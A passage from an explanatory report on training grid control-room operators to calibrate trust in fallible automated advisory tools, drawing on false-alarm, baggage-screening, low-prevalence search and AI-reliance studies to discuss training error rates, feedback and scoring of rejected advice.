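False alarms can do harm even if people keep responding to true ones. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), 19 of 26 surveyed controllers said false conflict alerts increased their workload, and 10 said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. Allendoerfer and colleagues mention an accident investigation that found someone had muffled an altitude-warning speaker with paper and masking tape, which would also have quieted true alerts.

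### Baggage screeners

Airport baggage screeners can also check an alarm against the raw data, which for them is an X-ray image. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 images, using a simulated explosives detector that put a red frame around anything suspicious.

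For every screener, the detector marked 48 of 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms, so 60 per cent of its alarms were true. The groups differed only in the kind of wrong alarm they got. One group got false alarms on bags with nothing dangerous in them. Another got miscues, in which the detector marked something harmless while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. The third group got a mixture.

Screeners in all three groups were equally willing to accept true alarms, and they found between 90 and 93 per cent of the bombs. Since the detector marked only 75 per cent, they must have found at least six in ten of the bombs it missed. Their trust ratings averaged only about 3 out of 7, but they still used the detector and searched for themselves. But screeners who got miscues missed more knives, by about eight percentage points, perhaps because they stopped searching once they had dealt with the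 red frame.

The experiment shows that professionals can use a detector well even when 40 per cent of its alarms are wrong. It can't show whether more wrong alarms would make them ignore true ones, because every group got the same number. Huegli and colleagues also left out seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, who may have handled the alarms worst. Bombs were also far more common than in real luggage. Even if one bag in 100 contained a bomb, which is still far more than in reality, only about 10 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be true. In the chemical-plant experiments, people under heavy workload began to ignore alarms at that level of accuracy.

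Huegli and colleagues recommend a second search of every bag that triggers an alarm, regardless of what the screener thinks. This would prevent screeners from dismissing true alarms, because the second search would check each one. An airport can do this because opening a harmless bag takes only a few minutes. Redispatching power stations after every alert would be more expensive, but a grid company could require a second calculation before an operator dismisses an alert.

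### Alarms in the power control room

An alarm about a line that is already over its limit is much like a conflict alert, because the operator can compare it with a live reading and may have already noticed the problem. If most such alarms are true and operators have time to check them, the evidence from controllers and screeners suggests there will be few cry-wolf problems.

Operators can't confirm a contingency alert from live readings, so it is closer to the hard-to-visualise conflicts, or to the chemical-plant experiment in which people couldn't check. If most of these alerts are also false, operators could learn to dismiss a tool even when its overall accuracy is excellent.

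To attribute an unanswered alarm in an incident report to the cry-wolf effect, an investigator would have to establish that the operator noticed the alarm and dismissed it because of earlier false alarms.

A grid company could learn more from its ordinary records by adapting the method that Wickens and colleagues used. Engineers would identify the true alerts afterwards, then compare how quickly operators responded to those from tools with many false alarms and those from tools with few. They would need to count actions taken before an alert separately, because an operator who has already fixed the problem has no reason to respond when the alert comes. They would also need to compare busy and quiet periods, since an operator who checks every alert on an ordinary afternoon may ignore them during a storm.

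## Why failure rates in training do not match those in service

Tool errors and the emergencies that tools warn of are both too rare to occur naturally in a few days of training, so instructors stage more of them. The staged errors mislead trainees in a different way than the staged emergencies do.

### How long a realistic course would take

Suppose 2 per cent of a tool's advisories are wrong, which makes it six times as error-prone as the earlier example of one error in 300. If errors are independent, a trainee who receives n advisories has a 0.98^n chance of seeing no error at all. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, that figure must be 0.05 or less, so

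n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

and the trainee needs 149 advisories. At five an hour this takes about 30 hours, nearly all of the 32 hours of emergency training that the old NERC rule required, and the trainee may get to practise on only one error. A 95 per cent chance of at least three errors takes 313 advisories, or about 63 hours. With the tool that errs once in 300 advisories, even one error takes 898 advisories, or 180 hours.

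Suppose instead that an instructor stages a session of 20 advisories, six of them wrong. Take a trainee with no other experience of the tool, who notices every error and gives every advisory equal weight, wherever it came from. After n more advisories at work, the trainee has seen 20 + n in all, and about 6 + 0.02n of them were wrong. The trainee's estimate of the error rate falls below 5 per cent when

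(6 + 0.02n) / (20 + n) < 0.05

which means n > 5 / 0.03, or about 167 more advisories. That is 33 hours of work at five advisories an hour, but more than three years at one a week. Getting below 3 per cent takes more than 540, and the estimate never quite reaches 2 per cent.

This trainee's only mistake is treating the session as a sample of ordinary work. Anyone who gives failures more weight than successes, or who rarely finds out when the tool was right, will take longer.

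The session has much less effect on the estimated error rate of an operator who already knows the tool. An operator who has seen 1,000 advisories, 20 of them wrong, will have seen 26 errors in 1,020 after the same session, so the estimate rises only from 2 to 2.5 per cent.

### Two inflated rates

Staged errors raise the failure rate, which makes the tool look worse than it is. Staged emergencies raise the event rate, which makes its alerts look better than they are. The contingency tool in the previous section catches 95 per cent of overloads and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless cases. Here is how the same tool looks in service and in a simulator session where half of the cases are real overloads:

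| | In service (1% overloads) | In training (50% overloads) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alerts that are true** | 16% | 95% |
| **Silences that hide an overload** | 0.05% | 5% |

After this session a trainee will expect 19 alerts in 20 to be true, but at work only about one in six will be. If the trainee's expectation were right, the first three alerts would all be false only about once in 8,000 times. In service, the chance is 59 per cent. After three false alerts, the trainee would have good reason to think the tool had broken, although it is working exactly as it did in the simulator. How strongly operators would react is a guess, but in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiment, failures after a reliable stretch damaged trust most.

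When the tool gives no alert, by contrast, it has missed an overload about a hundred times as often in training as in service. Trainees may therefore learn to trust alerts too much and be too slow to accept that no alert means no problem.

An instructor can't correct the first impression by adding false alarms if half the cases are real overloads. Even if the tool raised an alarm in every harmless case, 49 per cent of its alerts would still be true. To bring the figure down to 16 per cent, a session with ten overloads would need about 50 false alerts. At five alerts an hour, the 59 or so alerts in that session would take 12 hours. The trainee would spend most of that time on false alerts, which is realistic but a poor use of a simulator.

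### Uncertainty about the service rate

Trainers can't match the service failure rate, or even tell trainees what it is, unless they know it. If engineers review 500 advisories and find ten wrong, their best estimate is 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 3.6 per cent. If they review 300 and find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

An average error rate also does not show when the errors happen. A tool may do well on the grid its designers had in mind and badly when several lines are out for repair or a storm has knocked out measurements. Suppose it is wrong in 0.5 per cent of advisories in ordinary conditions and 30 per cent in unusual ones, and that one advisory in 20 comes in unusual conditions. The overall error rate is then about 2 per cent, but about three-quarters of the errors happen in unusual conditions.

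This changes both of the earlier calculations. A trainee who practises only in ordinary conditions has just a 53 per cent chance of seeing an error in 149 advisories. A session with six errors in 20 has an error rate far above the yearly average, but it matches the rate in unusual conditions. The session is a fair sample if the instructor sets it in a storm and the trainee remembers it as a session about storms, but it is misleading if the trainee expects the same error rate in ordinary conditions.

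Updates make the problem worse because they limit the evidence about each version. If a tool gives five advisories a week and its supplier revises the model every three months, engineers have about 65 advisories from which to judge each version. With a 2 per cent error rate, there is a 27 per cent chance that all 65 are correct. The next version may err more often, less often or in different places, so the old version's errors are a weak guide to the new one's reliability. An operator who remembers an old fault may go on distrusting advice that has since improved, and training that still uses old scenarios may encourage this distrust.

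### Training on too many targets

Baggage-screening experiments offer some evidence on how unrepresentative training affects people's later decisions. In *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013), students searched X-ray images of packed bags for sharp glass objects and metal tools. They had four seconds to view each image, clicked on any target they saw, did nothing if they saw none, and then got feedback.

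In each of three studies, the researchers put a target in 100% of the training bags for one group, 50% for another and 20% for the third. They didn't tell participants these rates. All three groups then took the same kind of test, in which 20 of 100 bags contained a target, and received feedback as they had in training.

In Study 1, 36 participants in three groups each trained on 400 bags, then took a test that used the same objects. The groups did not differ significantly in false alarms (here, clicks on something harmless), discrimination or response criterion. The group that had trained with targets in half the bags found slightly more targets, 78 per cent, than the other two groups, which found 71 and 72 per cent.

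In study 2, another 33 students trained in the same way but were tested on new objects from the same two categories. Study 3, with 34 students, also used new objects. In the earlier design, groups with a higher rate of targets had also seen more targets, so they had more practice at recognising them. To remove this difference, study 3 showed everyone exactly 100 targets, which took 100, 200 or 500 bags depending on the group.

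| Training bags with a target | Targets found in the test | False alarms in the test | Discrimination (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Study 2: 100%** | 72% | 42% | 0.78 |
| **Study 2: 50%** | 56% | 19% | 1.02 |
| **Study 2: 20%** | 48% | 17% | 1.01 |
| **Study 3: 100%** | 69% | 33% | 0.93 |
| **Study 3: 50%** | 59% | 20% | 1.06 |
| **Study 3: 20%** | 61% | 16% | 1.27 |

(A table in the paper gives 2 per cent false alarms for the last group in study 2. The 17 per cent in the text must be the right figure, because 2 per cent would imply a d′ of about 2.)

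People who had found a target in every training bag later reported targets in bags that had none. In study 2 they also took longer to find real targets. Discrimination did not differ significantly between groups in either study. In study 2 the response criterion, calculated with the formula given earlier, was 0.51 in the 20 per cent group and −0.19 in the 100 per cent group, which means the 100 per cent group was much more inclined to say that a target was present. An abstract reprinted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) describes a similar result from another simulated baggage search, in which putting targets in 98 per cent of bags increased false alarms.

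The groups trained with 50 and 20 per cent targets hardly differed in false alarms, and neither study found a significant difference. With about 11 people in each group, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the clear harm came from the most extreme course, in which every bag contained a target, so participants never practised leaving one alone. That is a much stronger distortion than six wrong advisories in 20.

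These studies concern how common the targets were, and their participants had no automated aid. Applying the results here means treating a wrong advisory as the target and the rejection of a correct one as the false alarm. This is an inference, but a fairly natural one, since in both cases a person has to pick out bad items after training that contained too many of them. If it holds, the difference between the studies is worrying, because the bias appeared when the test objects were unfamiliar, and the errors operators meet in service will often look different from the ones an instructor thought of.

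A shift like this is especially harmful when a tool is reliable. In study 2, the 100 per cent group found 24 percentage points more of the targets than the 20 per cent group and gave 25 points more false alarms. In a test with 20 targets in 100 bags, that means about five more targets found and 20 more false alarms, or four false alarms for each extra target. If an operator's decisions about advisories shifted by the same amount, and the tool had a 2 per cent error rate, the operator would reject about 51 more correct advisories for every extra wrong one caught. With one error in 300 advisories, the operator would reject 314 more.

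### The case for inflated rates

Instructors still have a good reason to stage more errors than occur in service, because people are bad at finding rare things. Madhavan and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched simulated baggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, based on millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening, reports very poor detection of the rarest items. An operator whose tool errs once in 300 advisories is looking for something rarer than any target in Wolfe's experiment.

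*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the true average is probably lower. The effect was about as large in professionals as in novices.

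Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many of these misses happened because participants had got so used to answering "no" that they did so before they could stop themselves. Participants caught many of the errors when the researchers let them change their last answer. However, Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, write that later experiments, including their own, failed to replicate this result.

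Peltier and Becker also summarise a 2007 paper in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the misses, such as making people respond more slowly or having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants got feedback. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, but they also gave more false alarms, so they had probably become readier to report a target without getting better at recognising one.

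*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports the same benefit without that drawback. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T was present in 10 per cent of ordinary trials. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either as a burst in which half the displays had a T or as "probes" scattered through the session, all of which had a T. The probes raised the overall share of targets from 10 to 25 per cent. Both methods increased detection in the ordinary trials, while false alarms stayed at around 2 per cent or less. But a T is easy to tell from an L when a person looks straight at it, which leaves little room for false alarms. A dubious switching recommendation is harder to judge, more like a dark shape in a suitcase, so Wolfe's result is the safer guide for trainers.

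The probes also helped mainly with targets that resembled them. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 81 students looked for a T or an O, and one letter appeared in 80 per cent of the probes. Detection of that letter in ordinary trials rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, which could be chance. A trainee who practises on stale line ratings may therefore become good at spotting them but improve little at spotting a breaker shown in the wrong position.

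Airports already use probes on the job. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who detects it immediately learns that the threat was fictitious. Managers use the results to monitor screeners and send low scorers for more training. According to Becker and colleagues, detection rose at airports that adopted the system, and screeners found the work more engaging. Probes may therefore work partly by keeping people alert.

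The fake threats projected into X-ray images of baggage aren't always convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found a visible flaw or an unlikely scenario in 34 per cent of images. The share was 8 per cent when the threat was in a piece of baggage and 65 per cent when it lay among loose items in a tray. A screener who can recognise fakes by their odd placement learns to find fakes rather than real threats. The same could happen in a control-room simulator if the staged errors are cruder than real ones.

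*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that probes (inserted test cases) did not improve detection over having two people read each image. Trainees also may not need to see many targets. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of permitted item instead, and could then search simulated baggage effectively.

### Feedback and how long expectations last

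In most of these experiments, the effect of rarity depends on whether people find out if they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when participants got feedback after every trial. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) compared people with and without feedback as they searched for a T among Ls in blocks with 80 or 20 per cent targets. The 106 participants who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The other 98, who got none, showed no reliable change in misses but gave more false alarms. Cox suggests that people who see few targets and get no feedback think they must be missing some, so they lower their standard for what counts as a target.

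Trainees who practise on frequent errors and then work with a reliable tool and little feedback may start to mistake unusual recommendations for errors as real errors become scarce. This is speculative, because other search experiments without feedback have often found no such shift.

There is better evidence that a practice session with feedback has a lasting effect. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people used a phone app to classify pictures of skin marks as melanoma or harmless moles. Each block had 80 pictures, with either 20 or 50 per cent melanomas, and with or without feedback. After a block with feedback, people were more ready to say "melanoma" in the next block if 50 per cent of the pictures had been melanomas, and less ready if 20 per cent had been. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. People's ability to tell melanomas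 from moles barely changed.

The shifts were small to moderate, but they did not fade measurably when people waited a day or more before the next block, and they were as large in the second half of that block as in the first. Wolfe compares this to learning a fact and suggests that the share of targets in training could affect people's criterion long after the course, particularly if they get little feedback at work. He notes that both blocks used almost the same task on the same app, so the effect may be weaker when people move from a classroom to real work.

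An earlier experiment by Wolfe and Michael Van Wert suggests that the effect of training fades sooner. They changed the share of targets gradually over 1,000 trials, and participants' criterion seemed to depend on the last two or three dozen. If operators judged a tool on its last 36 advisories, a training session would stop affecting them after 36 advisories at work, not 167 or more. The skin-mark experiment doesn't fit such a short memory, since the effect was still there after 40 pictures. How long the effect lasts may depend on whether people see the new block as a continuation of the old one, but neither experiment tested that.

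People can correct a wrong expectation only if their work shows them it is wrong. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a paper on identity checks, points out that nobody can give a screener feedback on every decision, because anyone who already knew the right answers wouldn't need the screener. The feedback screeners do get can also be one-sided. *You shall not pass* notes that people who check identity cards often find out when they have rejected a genuine card, because the owner produces other proof, but may never learn that they accepted a fake. An operator who rejects a good recommendation to relieve congestion gets no such correction.

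### Telling trainees the true rate

Instructors could explain that the session contains far more errors than trainees will meet at work. A trainee who believed this completely would not use the session to estimate the error rate at work, and the problem would disappear. Any other trainee would weigh the explanation against what they saw. In the pooling example, it would need as much weight as 167 advisories to bring the trainee's estimate below 5 per cent.

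Telling people what to expect does affect their decisions. Wolfe cites radiology experiments in which people searched harder after hearing that there was probably something to find. He also describes a search task in which every display contained at least one target. Participants told to expect "up to two" targets made more errors than those told to expect "one or two", because the first wording allowed for displays with none. But these instructions came before the task and did not contradict anything people had just experienced.

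Experience has often influenced people more than what they were told. In Bahner's experiment, seeing the aid miss faults in training prepared students for the next miss far better than a warning alone did. That warning was vague, and a specific figure might work better. But when Becker and colleagues gave participants feedback showing which trials were probes, detection rose by about as much as it did for people who couldn't tell which trials were probes. The researchers conclude that probes work by changing how common people think targets are. If so, people count events towards that estimate even when they know the events were staged.

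None of these experiments gave people an inflated number of tool errors, told them the true rate and then counted how often they rejected correct advice. Until one does, it is reasonable to tell operators the true rate, since this takes little effort, but unwise to assume that it undoes the effect of the training session. A single figure can also mislead. In the example of the tool that fails mostly in unusual conditions, an operator who believes the 2 per cent average will expect four times too many errors on an ordinary day and only a fifteenth of the errors that come in a storm.

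## Teaching failures without teaching general distrust

Besides telling operators the true failure rate, trainers can teach them when the tool fails, include more cases where its advice is correct, give feedback, change the order of events, or repeat the training in short refreshers. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, mostly with students, but apparently none with grid operators.

### Saying that the drill exaggerates

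Instructors can warn trainees that a session full of planted errors exaggerates the tool's error rate. Trainees who believe the warning shouldn't be misled, but the errors they have just seen may affect them more than the warning does. No experiment appears to have tested the effect of stating the failure rate alone. In the closest experiments, researchers warned people about AI errors in general terms or taught them how AI fails.

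In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked 131 people to sort images, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers told everyone that the AI was very good but made some errors. They also told about half the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school pupils eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the pupils read a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

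*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French school. Two days later, pupils solved science problems with a chatbot and could accept or replace a suggested prompt for each one. Half of the suggested prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The experiment therefore measured whether pupils accepted suggested prompts, which is related to accepting advice but isn't the same.

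The figures below compare people who did not get the warning or lesson with people who did. The d′ values, which measure how well people told good advice from bad, come from applying the earlier formula to each group's rates.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Peters and Scharlau** | 85.9% → 85.1% | 46.0% → 44.2% | 1.17 → 1.19 |
| **Puppart and Aru** | 80.9% → 63.2% | 55.9% → 48.7% | 0.73 → 0.37 |
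| **Clerc and colleagues (prompts)** | 79.2% → 74.4% | 66.7% → 51.5% | 0.38 → 0.62 |

The instruction to stay cautious changed almost nothing. In a more detailed analysis that allowed for how well each person had done alone, Peters and Scharlau found that participants told to be cautious gained slightly less from correct advice but did not clearly lose less from wrong advice.

The Estonian pupils became more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected nearly twice as much correct advice as the other group, while their acceptance of wrong advice fell by seven points, which was small enough to be chance. A general aversion to ChatGPT remains a plausible explanation. Puppart and Aru doubt it because an aversion should have reduced acceptance of wrong answers too, but that acceptance did fall, and the study had few pupils. Pupils who took longer over correct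 answers also tended to reject more of them, so taking longer did not guarantee better judgement.

The French workshop had the most encouraging result. Pupils who attended accepted fewer bad prompts and nearly as many good ones, and they were better at judging whether the chatbot's responses were correct. When they had accepted a bad prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. But when Clerc and colleagues calculated d′ for each pupil, the difference in discrimination (0.53 against 0.28) could be due to chance. They also assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start.

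The French pupils had practised judging responses and repairing prompts, whereas the Estonian pupils had only read about errors. This may explain the difference, though the tasks differed too. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier studies in which short texts or disclaimers reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, so written warnings don't always backfire. In their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that general warnings have weak and mixed effects, and that telling people where an AI tends to fail looks more promising.

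An instructor should therefore tell trainees how often the automation errs in service and how many errors were planted in the training. A general warning to stay sceptical doesn't help them decide which advisories to doubt.

### Teaching where the tool fails

A trainee who learns that a tool errs when a line rating is out of date can check the rating and keep trusting the tool in other cases. In Bahner's experiment, students who had seen an aid miss faults became warier when it didn't report a fault but no warier of its diagnoses, which gives some reason to hope that training can keep distrust this specific.

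In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told participants in three tasks about particular groups of cases where an AI performed badly. With these descriptions, people overrode more of the AI's systematic failures, although this varied a lot between tasks and groups of cases. They also relied on the AI more for cases that the descriptions didn't mention, where it was more accurate. Both changes helped, but in one task people were already right about 90 per cent of the time alone, and a much less accurate AI could do little to improve on that.

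Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, describe a lesson that a control room could copy. The trainee first sees a card with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy in particular conditions. For an AI that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs, average accuracy was 78 per cent, but only 62 per cent when the picture contained one to four lights. The trainee then decides a case with the AI's advice and finds out whether they were right and whether the AI was. Next, the trainee learns which wider group of cases this one belongs to, how well people and the AI do on that group, and whether to use the AI for it. At the end, the trainee repeats any lessons they got wrong.

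Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that this kind of teaching improved people's accuracy with the image detector but not with a language model that answered exam questions. They suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may know that the AI will probably fail on a question and still have no better answer.

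Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each question, before and after teaching them its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen became better at predicting when it would fail. But the study had no untaught comparison group, and people saw the same questions twice, so practice may explain some of the gain. Another limitation is that the participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends.

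The same experiment shows the main risk of this remedy. Participants' predictions improved in ten subject areas but got worse in four. Their accuracy fell from 64 to 12 per cent on questions about moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent on questions about machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied the descriptions to questions where they didn't clearly fit. Similarly, an operator who learns that a tool errs "in storms" might dismiss its alerts whenever it is windy.

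Stringham and colleagues offer two measures for deciding whether a failure pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the tool's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs within the pattern divided by the number of correct ones within it. Teaching a pattern with low coverage leaves most errors unexplained, and teaching one with a low error ratio discourages people from following advice that is usually right.

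The tool described earlier fails mostly in unusual conditions. Out of 1,000 advisories, 50 come in unusual conditions, and 15 of those are wrong. About five of the other 950 are wrong. The pattern "unusual conditions" therefore has a coverage of about 76 per cent and an error ratio of 15/35, or 0.43.

This pattern is well worth teaching, but not as a rule against using the tool in unusual conditions. An operator who followed that rule would avoid 15 errors but reject 35 correct advisories. A rule to check the measurements first in those conditions could catch the same errors without losing the correct advice, if the check works and there is time for it. Trainers would also have to revise the lesson after each update.

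### Showing where the tool helps

Adding correct advice makes a session more representative, but trainees learn little from advice that matches the answer they would have reached anyway. In Yang's memory experiment, correct advice raised trust most when it corrected someone's wrong answer. An instructor can find such cases by asking trainees to decide first and then showing them the tool's advice. Without the aid, the AutoCAMS students ordered the wrong first repair for about one fault in eleven, so even fairly competent trainees should make some mistakes that the tool can correct.

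These cases might also correct operators' inflated opinions of their own ability, which can hinder appropriate reliance on AI, according to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). But *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that this would change how much they use automation. Students in that study were about as confident in their own decisions as in an aid that was clearly better than they were, but their self-confidence didn't predict how much they used the aid. Their trust in the aid did predict how much they relied on its signal that nothing was wrong.

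Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, proposed using a driving simulator to show drivers an assistance system raising false alarms and missing hazards, but also protecting them from dangers they couldn't see or react to in time. This design is sensible for grid training too, but it is still a proposal without results.

The main objection is time, since a session with four errors needs nearly 1,200 correct advisories to match a service rate of one error in 300. Trainers could save time by having trainees review archived advisories with known outcomes. Reviewing 100 of them at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes, although trainees reading old cases aren't making decisions under pressure and may learn less. Choosing only impressive rescues would make the tool look better than it is, so the archive should include routine successes and the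 tool's real errors.

### Feedback on rejected advice

Trainees who reject a correct recommendation may think they have caught an error unless someone tells them otherwise. Feedback should point out this mistake as clearly as it points out the mistake of accepting wrong advice.

Wiczorek and Meyer tested feedback with 80 students who inspected simulated products by judging the lengths of bars. Half had an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, and the rest had one that was right 70 per cent. Everyone practised with their aid for 80 trials with feedback. In the next 200 trials, only half of each group still learned after every decision whether they had been right.

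| | Discrimination (d′) |
| --- | --- |
| **Students working alone** | 1.79 |
| **Students with the better aid, no feedback** | 2.00 |
| **Students with the better aid and feedback** | 2.48 |
| **The better aid by itself** | 2.60 |

For someone who leans towards neither answer, these values correspond to about 81, 84, 89 and 90 per cent correct decisions. Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone, so they wasted most of its advantage. With feedback, they nearly matched the aid, though always following it would still have been slightly better. Feedback therefore improved discrimination, and this result is the best evidence for any of these remedies.

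Practice with feedback was not enough by itself, because the students who later worked without feedback had also practised with it. This suggests trainers should continue feedback after operators return to work. The effect of feedback had little to do with trust, since students with the better aid followed it more when they got feedback but rated their trust in it about the same (3.4 and 3.3 out of 5).

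Feedback didn't help students with the poorer aid. They scored about 1.6 with or without feedback, which was worse than when they worked alone, because they kept following some of the aid's advice. The experiment supports using feedback to reduce disuse, but not to stop people from following a poor aid.

Wiczorek and Meyer always knew the right answer, which seriously limits how well their findings apply to grid work. An instructor knows it in the simulator, but after a real contingency alert an engineer would have to rerun the calculation with corrected data, and the operator might get the result days later. Feedback also needs to cover the wrong advice that trainees accepted. If it covered only the good advice they rejected, it could distort their judgement, because they would learn that rejecting advice gets them into trouble.

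### When to stage the failures

Starting with normal operation shows trainees what the tool is like when it works, which gives them something to compare its failures with. In Rittenberg's experiment, people who started with an aid no better than a coin toss kept losing trust in it even as it became perfect.

Peters and Scharlau provide some evidence that people can recover from a period of poor AI performance when it follows a reliable one. Their simulated AI was right about 90 per cent of the time for 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75, 60 and 45 per cent in three blocks of 24 images, before returning to 90 per cent for the last 72. Participants' d′ fell from 2.0 to about 1.35 during those three blocks and then returned to 2.0.

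This suggests neither lasting damage nor lasting benefit. Peters and Scharlau had expected people to do better after encountering the errors, but they didn't. The experiment also had no group that encountered the failures first, so it can't show that the order helped. The paper's abstract and results section contradict each other on whether trust rose or fell, so the trust ratings are inconclusive too.

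The main objection is that failures after a good run may do more damage, because they surprise people and leave less time for trust to recover. In the earlier trust model with the larger penalty for failures, the trainee's trust ends at 0.41 if four failures come in the middle of the half-day session, 0.61 if they come first and 0.12 if they come last. But the model doesn't capture the lasting harm that a bad start can do.

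A reasonable compromise is to start with a short run of normal work, then introduce the failures, and end with a longer run of correct advice. Instructors should vary the timing of the failures between sessions, because trainees who know when to expect them will be alert only at those times.

### Short refreshers

Operators who rarely see a tool fail may gradually stop checking it. A short refresher could restore the habit of checking without one long session full of errors. It could also correct distrust if it showed operators good advice they had recently rejected.

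No study of refreshers seems to have directly measured how often people accept correct and wrong advice. Miller's proposal includes a second session about a month after the first, but it would measure how much drivers remember, not whether a refresher helps. Wolfe's skin-mark experiment showed that a block of trials with feedback can affect decisions for at least a day, which is some reason to think short sessions matter.

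That persistence is also the main objection, because repeated drills can keep operators overestimating the tool's error rate. Suppose an operator sees one advisory a week at work, or 13 a quarter, and attends a quarterly refresher with 20 advisories, four of them wrong. If the operator gives all 33 equal weight, and the tool errs once in 300 advisories in service, the estimated error rate settles at about 12 per cent for as long as the refreshers continue. If the operator saw five advisories an hour at work, the refreshers would hardly affect the estimate. For tools that operators seldom use, refreshers should therefore consist mostly of correct advice and real cases.

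### Scoring rejected advice as well as caught errors

These remedies won't last if the final test rewards users for rejecting advice indiscriminately. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a test in which an organisation secretly plants mistakes in an AI's advice. Users pass if they recognise and reject the mistakes. Those who miss one may get a warning and, if the problem continues, a safety course. The test resembles the fake scam emails companies send their own staff.

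Such a drill can expose misuse, but it provides little evidence of disuse because it doesn't score how people respond to correct advice. Hunter and colleagues recognise that users might over-correct and become under-reliant, and recommend a debriefing after each drill. A debriefing may help, but the organiser still won't know who needs it most.

In a hypothetical exercise, a grid tool issues 40 advisories, of which 36 are correct and four are wrong. Two trainees each catch all four errors, but Trainee A also rejects two of the correct advisories, and Trainee B rejects 15 of them.

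| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wrong advisories rejected** | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **Correct advisories accepted** | 34 of 36 (94%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |
| **Right decisions overall** | 38 of 40 (95%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| **Rejections that were justified** | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| **Discrimination (d′)** | 2.78 | 1.49 |
| **Leaning (c)** | −0.11 | +0.54 |

(The formulas break down when someone accepts none of the wrong advice, so the last two rows add half a case to each count, a standard correction that Peters and Scharlau also use.)

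Both trainees score four out of four on a test that counts only caught errors. Someone who rejected all 40 advisories without reading them would get the same score. But Trainee B makes fewer right decisions than someone who accepts all 40 and is right about 36.

Trainee B did worse than Trainee A in this exercise, because B's 13 extra rejections caught no errors. This is true even if missing an error is far worse than rejecting good advice.

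The exercise can't establish that the two trainees would catch equally many errors in future. Someone who catches only 47 per cent of errors in the long run still has about a one in 20 chance of catching four out of four. Over a longer period, Trainee B might therefore catch more errors through caution than Trainee A would through judgement. It is much more certain that Trainee B rejects good advice more often. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run rejection rate is about 1 to 19 per cent for Trainee A and about 26 to 59 per cent for Trainee B. An exercise with few errors therefore measures disuse better than it measures error detection, the skill it was designed to test.

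A trainer could set two pass marks, such as catching at least three of the four errors and rejecting no more than four of the 36 correct advisories. The second should depend on the consequences of rejecting a correct advisory. The trainer should also count late acceptances as rejections, and ask for reasons before marking any rejection as a mistake. A company that follows PER-005-2 could write both pass marks into its standard for the task.

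### Looking for disuse in override logs

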